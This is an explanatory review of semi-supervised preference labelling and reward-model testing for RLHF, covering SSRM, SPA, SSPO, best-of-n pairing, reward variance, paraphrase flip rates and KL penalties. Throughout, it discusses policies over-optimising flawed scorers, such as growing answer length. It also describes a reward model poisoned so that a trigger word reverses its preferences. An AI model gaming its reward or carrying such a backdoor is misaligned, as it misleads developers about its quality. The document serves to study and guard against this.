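Researchers in image classification had already met this problem. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network trained naively on its own labels overfits to the wrong ones, which is called *confirmation bias*. One of the paper's remedies was to set a minimum number of gold-labelled examples in every training batch. In the invented example, a random batch of 64 pairs would contain about nine gold pairs, and a developer could require 32. This gives the gold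 labels more influence but adds no new evidence. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer gold labels, and that much of the damage probably happens early in training. The first round of pseudo-labels therefore needs the most care, and it comes from the weakest scorer.

### Scorers trained on their own labels

He et al. tested the full cycle, which they call SSRM, on three models. Their scorer reads both answers together and gives the probability that each is better. They kept a pair when the probability of the assigned label was at least 0.8. Each round restarted from the original model, so errors could pass from one round to the next only through the labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. Its last column is for a scorer trained on gold labels for the whole dataset.

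| Model | Gold labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | none added | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | |

For Llama3-8B, pseudo-labelling helped about as much as having four times as many gold labels, since 175,000 gold labels alone gave 83.7%. Improving the scorer also improved a policy trained on its labels. The researchers used the Gemma scorers to label pairs, then trained a small language model on those pairs with DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the model scored 1.76 with the original scorer's labels and 2.29 with the improved scorer's. Both scores are poor, but the model had scored 1.41 without preference training.

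The averages do not show that PairRM got worse in one category. He and colleagues took this already trained scorer and trained it further on only its own labels. Its accuracy on "Chat Hard", the category of difficult conversational pairs, fell from 53.3% to 38.4% in two rounds and ended at 43.0%, below chance. They explain that the ordinary chat pairs favour longer answers while the hard ones favour simpler answers, and that a small model struggles to fit both. Llama3-8B improved on the hard pairs, from 40.8% to 59.2%. A decline like PairRM's would be expected if the training had reinforced a preference for long answers, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

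After three rounds, the Gemma scorer's confidence also matched its accuracy better. This is reassuring about the average pair, but it doesn't show what kinds of errors the scorer makes. A scorer that gives 10,000 pairs 90% confidence and ranks 9,000 of them correctly is perfectly calibrated on those pairs, even if all 1,000 errors favour a verbose wrong answer.

Even the smallest gold set in these experiments had far more than a few thousand labels. He et al. warn that when labels are scarce, the first scorer may be too weak to label anything reliably, and its errors could then spread through later rounds.

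### A policy that labels its own outputs

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used no separate scorer. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 gold labels with DPO, then ran three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to every prompt and labelled them using DPO's implicit reward, which compares the policy with the starting model. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

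The method, SPA, discards nothing. For the 10% of pairs with the least confident labels, it mixes 90% of the loss on the assigned label with 10% of the loss on the opposite one. A policy may be a poor judge of labels that it has just assigned, so the method measures confidence with an exaggerated version of the current policy. If h is the current policy's raw output for the next token and h₀ is that of the policy at the start of the round, the exaggerated version uses

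(1 + λ)h − λh₀

with λ falling from 1/2 to 1/8 over the three rounds. This approximates a policy that has moved further in the direction of training.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy's win rate rose from 7.7% after DPO on the gold labels to 21.1% after three rounds. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 9.0% to 15.4%. A model trained on all of the dataset's roughly 60,000 labels reached a length-controlled rate of only 11.8%. With about 500 gold labels, two rounds raised the length-controlled rate from 7.9% to 10.4%.

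Most of the gain came from the new pairs. Without special treatment of doubtful labels, the length-controlled rate was already 14.4%. The choice of comparison model in the implicit reward mattered more. In one round of labelling, comparing the policy with the original model gave 15.1%, comparing it with the previous round's policy gave 13.7%, and using the policy's probabilities alone gave 12.8%. Comparison with the original model isolates what preference training changed, whereas a raw probability also reflects how predictable the text is.

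A policy trained on labels from PairRM, which its developers had trained on about 500,000 comparisons, had a length-controlled rate of 11.9%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a fixed scorer becomes outdated as the policy's outputs change, whereas the policy's own scores adapt. But they adapt by learning from labels the policy made itself. D2PO addresses the same shift by updating its scorer with new gold labels.

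The growth in answer length is the clearest sign that SPA reinforced an error. The starting model's answers averaged 901 characters. DPO on the gold labels doubled this to 1,802, and two rounds of self-labelling raised it to 2,749, despite a 300-token cap on the generated training answers. In the third round, the raw win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1% while the length-controlled rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%, so a developer who looked only at raw win rates would have continued training. For Llama-3-8B, self-labelling raised the raw rate by 9.5 points but the length-controlled rate by only 0.9. Subtracting a small length penalty during labelling reduced the average to 2,448 characters, but it also lowered the length-controlled rate after two rounds from 16.2% to 14.5%.

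### Labelling single answers against a threshold

SSRM and SPA both need two answers to each prompt. Many developers instead have large collections of single answers, originally gathered to train a model by imitation. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use the labelled pairs to find a score that separates good answers from bad ones, then label each single answer by the side on which it falls. Their method, SSPO, does this in a single training run and has no separate scorer. The policy supplies the score:

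r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens, so the score is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant β. On gold pairs, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a required margin Δ between the two scores:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − Δ)

The threshold δ is the value that minimises the expected share of answers on the wrong side:

P(win) × share of winning answers below δ + P(lose) × share of losing answers above δ

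To estimate the two shares, the method places a small bell curve on each score in the current batch of gold pairs and adds up the curves separately for winners and losers. It then searches numerically for the best threshold δ. Scores drift as the policy changes, so the method standardises them and updates the threshold gradually, keeping 95% of the old value at each step. The developer sets P(win), the assumed share of single answers that are good, and 0.5 worked best.

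An unlabelled answer above δ counts as a winner against an imaginary answer that scores exactly δ, with a loss of −log σ(r − δ). An answer below δ counts as a loser, with a loss of −log σ(δ − r). The total loss is

γ × loss on gold pairs + (1 − γ) × loss on single answers

where γ = max{n_L / (n_L + n_U), e^(−λt)}, t is the training step, and n_L and n_U are the numbers of gold pairs and single answers. Training therefore begins with the gold pairs alone and shifts towards the pseudo-labels. With λ at 0.001, the gold pairs' weight halves about every 690 steps. For 611 gold pairs and 20,786 single answers, it can't fall below 2.9%. The schedule did slightly better than a fixed weight of 0.5, by 0.7 points of length-controlled win rate for a Mistral policy with 611 gold pairs.

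SSPO has no confidence filter, and its loss gives the most weight to the least certain labels. For an answer labelled as a winner, the gradient with respect to the score r has size σ(δ − r), where δ is the threshold. This is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.12 two points above it. Training pushes each answer's score further from the threshold, on whichever side it started. Lee and colleagues describe the signal as strong far above the threshold, but their formula gives the reverse.

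### Do winning and losing scores separate?

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. Let the scores of winning and losing answers have means μ_w and μ_l, with μ_w the higher, and tails no heavier than those of normal distributions with standard deviations σ_w and σ_l. The theorem concerns a threshold that lies t₁ above the losers' mean and t₂ below the winners' mean. If

n_L × (exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)) ≤ α

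then, with probability at least 1 − α, every losing answer in the gold data scores below the threshold and every winning answer above it. The proof bounds the chance that any one answer crosses the threshold and adds up these chances over all the answers.

With 611 pairs, equal spreads and α at 5%, this condition requires the threshold to lie 4.5 standard deviations from each mean, so the means must be nine standard deviations apart. By comparison, if the scores are normal and independent and the scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the means are only 0.95 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold puts 32% of answers on the wrong side. The theorem therefore describes a scorer that hardly ever makes a mistake on the gold pairs. Lee and colleagues present it as a conceptual foundation. When the scores overlap, the practical threshold still minimises errors, but there is no guarantee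 that it makes few.

Training can separate the scores of winning and losing answers, and in one reported run the overlap between them shrank markedly. But the policy learned from those same gold pairs, so this doesn't show that the scores of unlabelled answers separate equally well.

Applying a single threshold also means comparing answers to different prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference labels contain no information about such comparisons. Here the score is an average log-probability, so a stock answer to a common question may score above the threshold and a correct but unusually worded answer below it. SPA's weakest labels also came from the policy's probabilities alone, without comparing them to those of a starting model.

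### What the single answers contributed

To test how well SSPO tolerates wrong labels, Lee and colleagues built a toy task in which each prompt was ten random words and the shortest word counted as better than the longest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 1,000 unlabelled examples plus a few labelled pairs. With 10, 50 and 100 correctly labelled pairs, SSPO reached 84.1%, 87.9% and 96.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2%, 77.7% and 84.6% for the best competing method. When 30% of the labels were flipped, SSPO's lead shrank to 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

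With half the labels flipped, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy with ten pairs. Lee and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which word is better. Something else must explain the result, such as GPT-2's existing preference among words, the choice of training settings or luck with so few pairs. With 50 and 100 pairs, accuracy fell to 65.6% and 56.3%, closer to the 50% expected from uninformative labels.

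Lee and colleagues' main claim is that SSPO trained on 1% of the UltraFeedback labels consistently beats strong competing methods trained on 10%. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also trained a control that combined DPO on the gold pairs with plain imitation of all the single answers, treating every one as good.

| Method | 611 gold labels (1%) | 6,113 gold labels (10%) |
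|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| DPO plus imitation of the single answers | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

The claim holds for Mistral on this measure but not on the raw win rate, where SSPO reached 18.1% with 1% of the labels and SPA reached 18.7% with 10%. It also fails for Llama3-8B, where SSPO reached 14.8% on the length-controlled measure with 1% of the labels and KTO, a variant of DPO, reached 16.7% with 10%.

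Even for Mistral, most of SSPO's lead over the methods trained without the single answers came from adding those 20,786 well-written answers, and sorting them into winners and losers added little. With 611 gold labels, adding the answers without pseudo-labels raised DPO's win rate by 9.5 points, and SSPO did only 0.2 points better than this control. SSPO's advantage was 1.6 points over the same control built on SimPO, the loss that SSPO uses for its gold pairs. Tests of pseudo-labelling methods should include this control, because new text can improve a policy regardless of how the text is labelled.

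These experiments also tested SSRM with far fewer labels than He and colleagues used. With 611 labels, Mistral reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.9% under SSRM, below the 17.0% it reached under DPO without pseudo-labels. Llama3-8B did better under SSRM, with 14.9% against 12.1%. These mixed results fit He and colleagues' warning about weak first scorers, though differences in how the two methods train the policy may also have contributed.

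### Pairing the best and worst of many samples

When a scorer labels the policy's own outputs, the developer also decides which outputs to pair. A common recipe draws five answers per prompt, pairs the highest-scored with the lowest-scored and trains on the pair with DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of answers, using a strong public scorer, and found that drawing more helped only up to a point, although more answers should give a better winner and a clearer contrast. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.23% with 5 answers per prompt, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. All four were far above the 23.75% the model scored before this training.

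Random error in the scores can't explain the decline. If a scorer has independent normal errors and ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, the best and worst of five answers typically lie 2.3 standard deviations apart on its scale, and at that gap the label is right 95% of the time. For the best and worst of 400, the gap is about 5.9 standard deviations and the label is almost never wrong. Picking the best and worst from more answers should therefore make the labels more accurate, though it also makes the pairs less typical of what the policy writes.

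Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Training on the most extreme pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best policy. They argue that under the DPO loss, the policy learns little from pairs with a wide score gap. Their derivation puts the scorer's rewards into that loss, but the loss uses the policy's own implicit reward. The argument therefore works only if pairs with distant scores are also easy for the policy to tell apart, which seems plausible when one answer is badly flawed.

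To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer caused the problem, they varied each separately, using 400 samples per prompt. The length-controlled win rates were as follows:

| Chosen answer | Rejected: lowest score | Rejected: 2 standard deviations below mean | Rejected: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above mean | 39.4% | 50.7% | 46.8% |

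Replacing the very worst answer helped far more than replacing the very best, probably because the worst of 400 answers is a rare failure and learning to avoid it does little to improve the policy's usual answers. Pairs with scores too close together also did badly. The rate was 28.4% when the winner was the highest-scoring answer and the loser scored two standard deviations above the mean.

Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend taking the lowest-scored of five random answers as the loser and the highest-scored of all n answers as the winner. With this rule, performance generally improved as n rose from 5 to 200, though it dropped slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

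They acknowledge that the rule assumes a strong scorer. Using the top-scored answer as the winner is riskier when the scorer was fitted to few labels. In the earlier example with 100 rarely compared kinds of bad output, the 50 samples almost always included an output of a kind that had won its only comparison by chance, and the scorer picked it. Here such an output would become the preferred answer in a training pair, and DPO would make it more likely. A developer with such a weak scorer has reason to keep n small for the winner as well, and to have people check a sample of the chosen answers before training on them.

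## Testing the scorer before a policy is trained on it

A developer who uses a label to test a scorer can't also train the scorer on that label. With 1,000 comparisons, the developer might hold back 200, enough to estimate how often the scorer agrees with people, within a wide margin of error. Agreement on those pairs is weaker evidence about how a policy trained on the scorer will turn out. Other tests help predict that, and some need no labels.

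### Held-out accuracy and its margin of error

If a scorer ranks a share p of n held-out pairs correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% measured accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±6.4 points with 200 test pairs, ±4 with 500 and ±2 with 2,000. Ranking 140 of 200 pairs correctly is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 76%.

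The formula assumes the pairs are independent. Suppose the 200 pairs come from only 20 prompts, and results on pairs with the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The set then gives about as much information as 71 independent pairs, and the interval widens to ±10.6 points. One pair from each of 200 prompts is a better test, provided none of those prompts appears in the training data.

To compare two scorers, a developer should run both on the same pairs and look at the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 40 of 200 pairs and the first is right on 25 of those, the first is 5 percentage points more accurate on the full set. The 95% interval on that difference is about ±6 points, so the second scorer could actually be more accurate.

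Mistakes in the test labels pull the measured accuracy towards 50%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect scorer gets 75% and a scorer that is right 80% of the time gets 65%. A measured accuracy in the sixties may therefore be respectable if a second person would agree with only about 70% of the labels.

### Test pairs that resemble the trained policy's outputs

Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so a scorer that has learned a wrong rule can still rank them correctly. Hwang and colleagues found an extreme case when they swapped colours to test scorers that worked from camera images. With 500 labelled pairs per task, an ordinary scorer for pulling the larger cube ranked every held-out pair correctly, but only 5.3% of pairs after the swap.

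The test pairs also have to allow for the shift from other models' answers to the policy's own. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five scorers on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and other models' answers from UltraFeedback. The scorer trained only on other models' answers ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. For the scorer trained only on the policy's outputs, the figures were 63.0% and 66.0%. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have preferred the first scorer, but scorers that were more accurate on UltraFeedback and less accurate on the policy's outputs gave poor policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

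Outputs from the starting policy only roughly resemble those of the trained one. Before training, a developer can approximate the trained policy's outputs more closely by drawing 16 or 64 outputs per prompt and using the top-scored ones in some of the test pairs. With 200 labels, a reasonable split would be 100 pairs of ordinary outputs, 50 pairs of high-scoring outputs, and 50 pairs in which a suspected bias, such as length, favours the worse answer. Separate results for the three groups are more useful than an average, which could hide a failure on the last group. Fifty pairs give an interval of about ±13 points, which is narrow enough to detect a collapse like the robot scorer's but not a small decline.

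### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality directly. They trained ten scorers from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every scorer took a turn as the gold scorer while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they computed

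(gold reward gained by optimising the proxy) / (gold reward gained by optimising the gold scorer itself)

and compared this ratio with the proxy's accuracy. More accurate proxies generally gave better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different ones. Hwang and colleagues found a much closer relation, in a very different experiment.

| | Wen and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
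|---|---|---|
| Task | Chat, code, maths and safety prompts | A simulated robot arm that picks up and places a puck |
| How the scorers differed | Share of training labels flipped | Training method, with or without stated reasons |
| Test pairs | Answers from several language models in RewardBench | Movements from a task absent from training |
| Policy training | Best-of-n, or PPO without a KL penalty | Reinforcement learning on recorded movements |
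| Measure of success | Share of the possible gain in gold reward | Task success rate |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.64 for PPO | 0.924 |

Wen and colleagues call their correlations weak, although many researchers would call 0.64 moderate. A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation in the PPO results unexplained, so researchers can use accuracy to help rule out a bad scorer but not to choose reliably between two decent ones.

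The robot study's scorers differed mainly in whether they had learned a rule that carried over to a new task, and the test pairs came from that task, so they tested that difference directly. Training on recorded movements also left less room for over-optimisation. But the comparison covered only four training methods, with accuracies between 54.7% and 66.3% on 100 test pairs. If the coefficient came from four averages, its 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to almost 1. The result suggests that accuracy predicts much better when the test targets the scorer's likely mistake, but I wouldn't expect the same coefficient with language models.

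Wen and colleagues also tried several ways to make accuracy more predictive, measuring success by the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. Testing on answers from the model they would later optimise raised the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues. The results probably differ because Wen's ten scorers were all trained on the same texts and differed only in label noise, so none was especially weak on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues varied the texts, as happens when a developer chooses between a borrowed scorer and one trained on local data.

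The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the scorer's accuracy predicted the result best when the preferred answers ranked high and the rejected ones in the middle. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better. This supports including high-scoring outputs in the test set when the policy will be trained with PPO.

Matching the prompts helped too, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, whereas accuracy on other subjects had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, accuracy on maths pairs predicted even maths results poorly, with a correlation of 0.15. Calibration, meaning how well the scorer's confidence matches its accuracy, barely predicted results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

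Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions a little. But when the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO, and for best-of-n the benefit faded quickly on a small budget. A developer with few labels can collect two answers per prompt and cover more prompts.

### Accurate scorers that barely separate the policy's outputs

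Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Reinforcement learning depends on it, because it raises the probability of an output roughly in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the outputs that the policy is likely to write score nearly the same, training has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs to a prompt:

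Var(r) = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two independent outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles. The bound covers the gold reward as well as the proxy, and it holds however accurate the scorer is.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers, and two scorers give scores that run from 0 to 1 across a wide range of texts.

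| Answer | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Second | 2 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Third | 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Scorer A ranks all six possible pairs correctly, while scorer B ranks four (67%) correctly. But if the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, its average quality at first rises 14 times as fast under B. A KL penalty makes A's disadvantage permanent. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy under A raises the average quality from 2.5 to only 2.75, while the best policy under B reaches 3.12. Without a penalty and with unlimited training, A would produce the better policy, because A leads it to the fourth answer and B leads it to the third. Best-of-n would also work better with A, since it uses only the ranking.

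Multiplying A's scores by ten or weakening the penalty would speed up training, but either change would magnify A's errors on texts outside these four answers just as much.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a public scorer as the gold reward. They also made a version of the gold scorer that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

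| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scorer | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scorer with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

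Training against the squeezed scorer raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate scorers. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained scorers worked better than the gold scorer. Across the five trained scorers and the squeezed one, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

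Part of that contrast comes from the squeezed scorer, which no developer would deliberately build. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs ranked the five trained scorers in the same order as reward variance did, so a developer could have used either to choose among them. Variance can also mislead, as in a second experiment where the public scorer with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but gold reward did not rise to match because the scorer was inaccurate. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy was trained on a proxy rather than on the gold scorer.

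A developer can measure how much a scorer's scores vary among outputs for the same prompt without any preference labels. The developer draws 16 outputs from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, scores them, computes the variance for each prompt, and averages over prompts. Before comparing scorers, the developer should divide each one's scores by their standard deviation over the same varied set of texts. The result applies only to that policy, because a scorer that separates one model's outputs well may barely separate another's.

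### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

The labelled test pairs can also show whether a scorer's rankings stay the same after changes that shouldn't affect them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Most of the changes affect both answers equally, so the better answer should stay better. Averaged over all the changes, an ordinary scorer's accuracy fell by 15.3 points on chat, 9.2 on safety and 20.7 on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5.0, 11.8 and 4.9 points, respectively.

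One of the changes exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In its maths problems, the final answer was always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a leading scorer's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%.

A fall in accuracy understates how many rankings changed, because some wrong rankings become right. If 10% of pairs go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 6 points. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a flip rate, the share of initially correct rankings that a change reverses. The table gives its results on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs.

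| Scorer | Correct before any change | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Deliberately poisoned, 7 billion | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These are worst-case figures. In the rewording test, GPT-4o replaced the words that most influenced the score, repeating this up to 15 times or until the ranking flipped. A single random paraphrase would flip far fewer pairs. The worst case is still relevant because a policy under training also searches for wording that scores well.

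Adding phrases is a less convincing test. The researchers ended the better answer with a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse one with a claim that it was safe. They treat the content as unchanged, but a person might reasonably mark down a good answer that ends with a false warning about itself.

The last row of the table shows the risk of using a scorer that someone else trained. Its makers poisoned a tenth of its training data so that a trigger word in the prompt would reverse its preferences, and the trigger flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings. Without the trigger, this scorer was the most accurate of the four and the least affected by rewording and added phrases, so it would have come first in every ordinary test.

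A developer can run a milder version on the existing test set by having a language model paraphrase both answers in each pair. If the scorer ranked 140 of 200 pairs correctly and paraphrasing flips its ranking on 14 of those, the flip rate is 10%, with an interval of 6% to 16%. Someone should check about 50 of the changed pairs to confirm that the better answer is still better. To test for a particular bias, the developer can change only the worse answer, for example by making it longer or adding formatting without adding content.

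A low flip rate shows that the scorer is consistent, but not that it is right. For example, a scorer that always picked the longer answer would pass any paraphrase test that kept the lengths roughly the same.

### Best-of-n as a rehearsal

In the tests so far, people don't judge the outputs that the scorer selects. Best-of-n sampling adds this check with little work. The developer draws 64 outputs for each of 100 new prompts and finds the top-scored output among the first 16 and among all 64. People then compare the best-of-16 winner with an ordinary output, and the best-of-64 winner with the best-of-16 winner. The two winners will be the same output for about a quarter of the prompts, which then need no second comparison, so the test takes about 175 comparisons.

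The first comparison tests whether selecting by the scorer helps at all, and the second tests whether selecting from more samples still helps. With 75 comparisons, the confidence interval is about ±11 points, so the best-of-64 winner would have to lose more than about 61% of the time before the developer could be confident of a decline. Detecting a 55% loss rate would take nearly 400 comparisons.

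Wen and colleagues plotted similar curves, using a model as the gold scorer in place of people. With one gold scorer, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The proxies' accuracy didn't predict this difference, but plotting the curves before training would have shown it.

Passing the rehearsal is weaker evidence than failing it, because best-of-64 moves the outputs by a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats and PPO usually goes much further. Proxy reward is a better basis than KL divergence for comparing the two methods, so the developer should record its average at each n. The rehearsal has checked the scorer only up to the highest average at which people still preferred the winners, and the developer can use that value as a reference during training. The rehearsal also can't detect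 low reward variance, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores.

### What public benchmarks add

A public benchmark requires no labels from the developer and covers many more situations than 200 local pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, the scorer has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so scorers are less likely to have been trained on them. One area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This test complements reward variance by showing whether a scorer's large gaps reflect quality.

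The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 scorers each choose among 16 answers from one 8-billion-parameter model, on tasks such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The scorers' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average task results. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that scorers with higher benchmark scores tended to give larger gains from best-of-n on code and maths.

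For PPO, a scorer's benchmark score was much less closely related to the quality of the trained policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 scorers, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Scorers with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as a DPO model trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. Above a decent minimum, a higher benchmark score improved the policy little.

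A mismatch between scorer and policy did more damage than a mediocre benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the scorer started from a different model than the policy or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. The mismatched models were two separately trained versions of the same base model. Some of the top-ranked scorers hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading scorer's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished scorer. Razin and colleagues also found that which of four public scorers worked best depended on the policy.

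A high rank also doesn't replace a local test. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer in the flip-rate table ranked first in Malik and colleagues' table, with a score of 84.1, yet it agreed with only 61.9% of HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but a developer whose users resemble the labellers would want to know about the disagreement.

### A pass-or-stop checklist

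The full sequence takes about 425 labels: 200 held-out pairs, 50 checks of reworded pairs and 175 comparisons for the rehearsal. A developer who can't collect that many could drop the best-of-64 comparison and check fewer reworded pairs. A result between the two thresholds is a reason to collect more labels or use a gentler method, such as best-of-n with a small n. No study supports the exact thresholds marked "judgment" in the last column.

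| Test | Go ahead if | Stop or repair if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 pairs of the policy's own outputs, a third of them high-scoring | Accuracy is 65% or more | Accuracy is 58% or less | At 58% the interval reaches 50%, the rate for guessing; 65% is judgment |
| 50 pairs in which a suspected bias favours the worse answer | Accuracy is 64% or more | Accuracy is below 50% | At 64% the interval clears 50%; the stop level is judgment |
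| Reward variance on the policy's outputs | It is close to the highest among the candidate scorers | The standard deviation is less than half the highest | Judgment; the theory gives no cut-off |
| One ordinary paraphrase of each test pair | Fewer than 10% of correct rankings flip | More than 20% flip | Judgment |
| Best-of-16 winner against an ordinary output, 100 prompts | People prefer the winner at least 60% of the time | They prefer it less than 50% of the time | At 60% the interval clears 50%; the stop level is judgment |
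| Best-of-64 winner against best-of-16 winner, about 75 prompts | People prefer the best-of-64 winner at least half the time | They prefer it less than 39% of the time; treat the best-of-16 proxy reward as the limit | At 39% the interval falls below 50%; the pass level is judgment |
| Origin of a borrowed scorer, for PPO | It shares the policy's starting model and training prompts | It shares neither | Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs, on one policy |
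| RewardBench 2 score of a borrowed scorer, for PPO | It is 50 or more | It is well below 50 | The same runs; the exact cut-off is judgment |

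## Training the policy against a scorer that may be wrong

A scorer that passes its tests will still overrate some outputs, and training tends to push the policy toward them. Without new labels to correct the scorer, a developer can still change how the scores are used in training. The simplest way is to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

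Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, because they had found its results disappointing. They tested penalties of different strengths with a policy and a scorer of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL from the starting policy, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. A stronger penalty also made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would have done.

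They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

Later experiments show that a KL penalty can prevent a collapse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained policies against single scorers fitted to labels, a quarter of which were wrong. A penalty strength of 0.2 stopped the gold reward from falling but left its final value much lower than it could have been. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the policy's win rate and lowered its proxy reward. Neither result contradicts Gao and colleagues, because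 both compare policies after the same amount of training rather than at the same KL. A penalty that only slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point would produce the same pattern.

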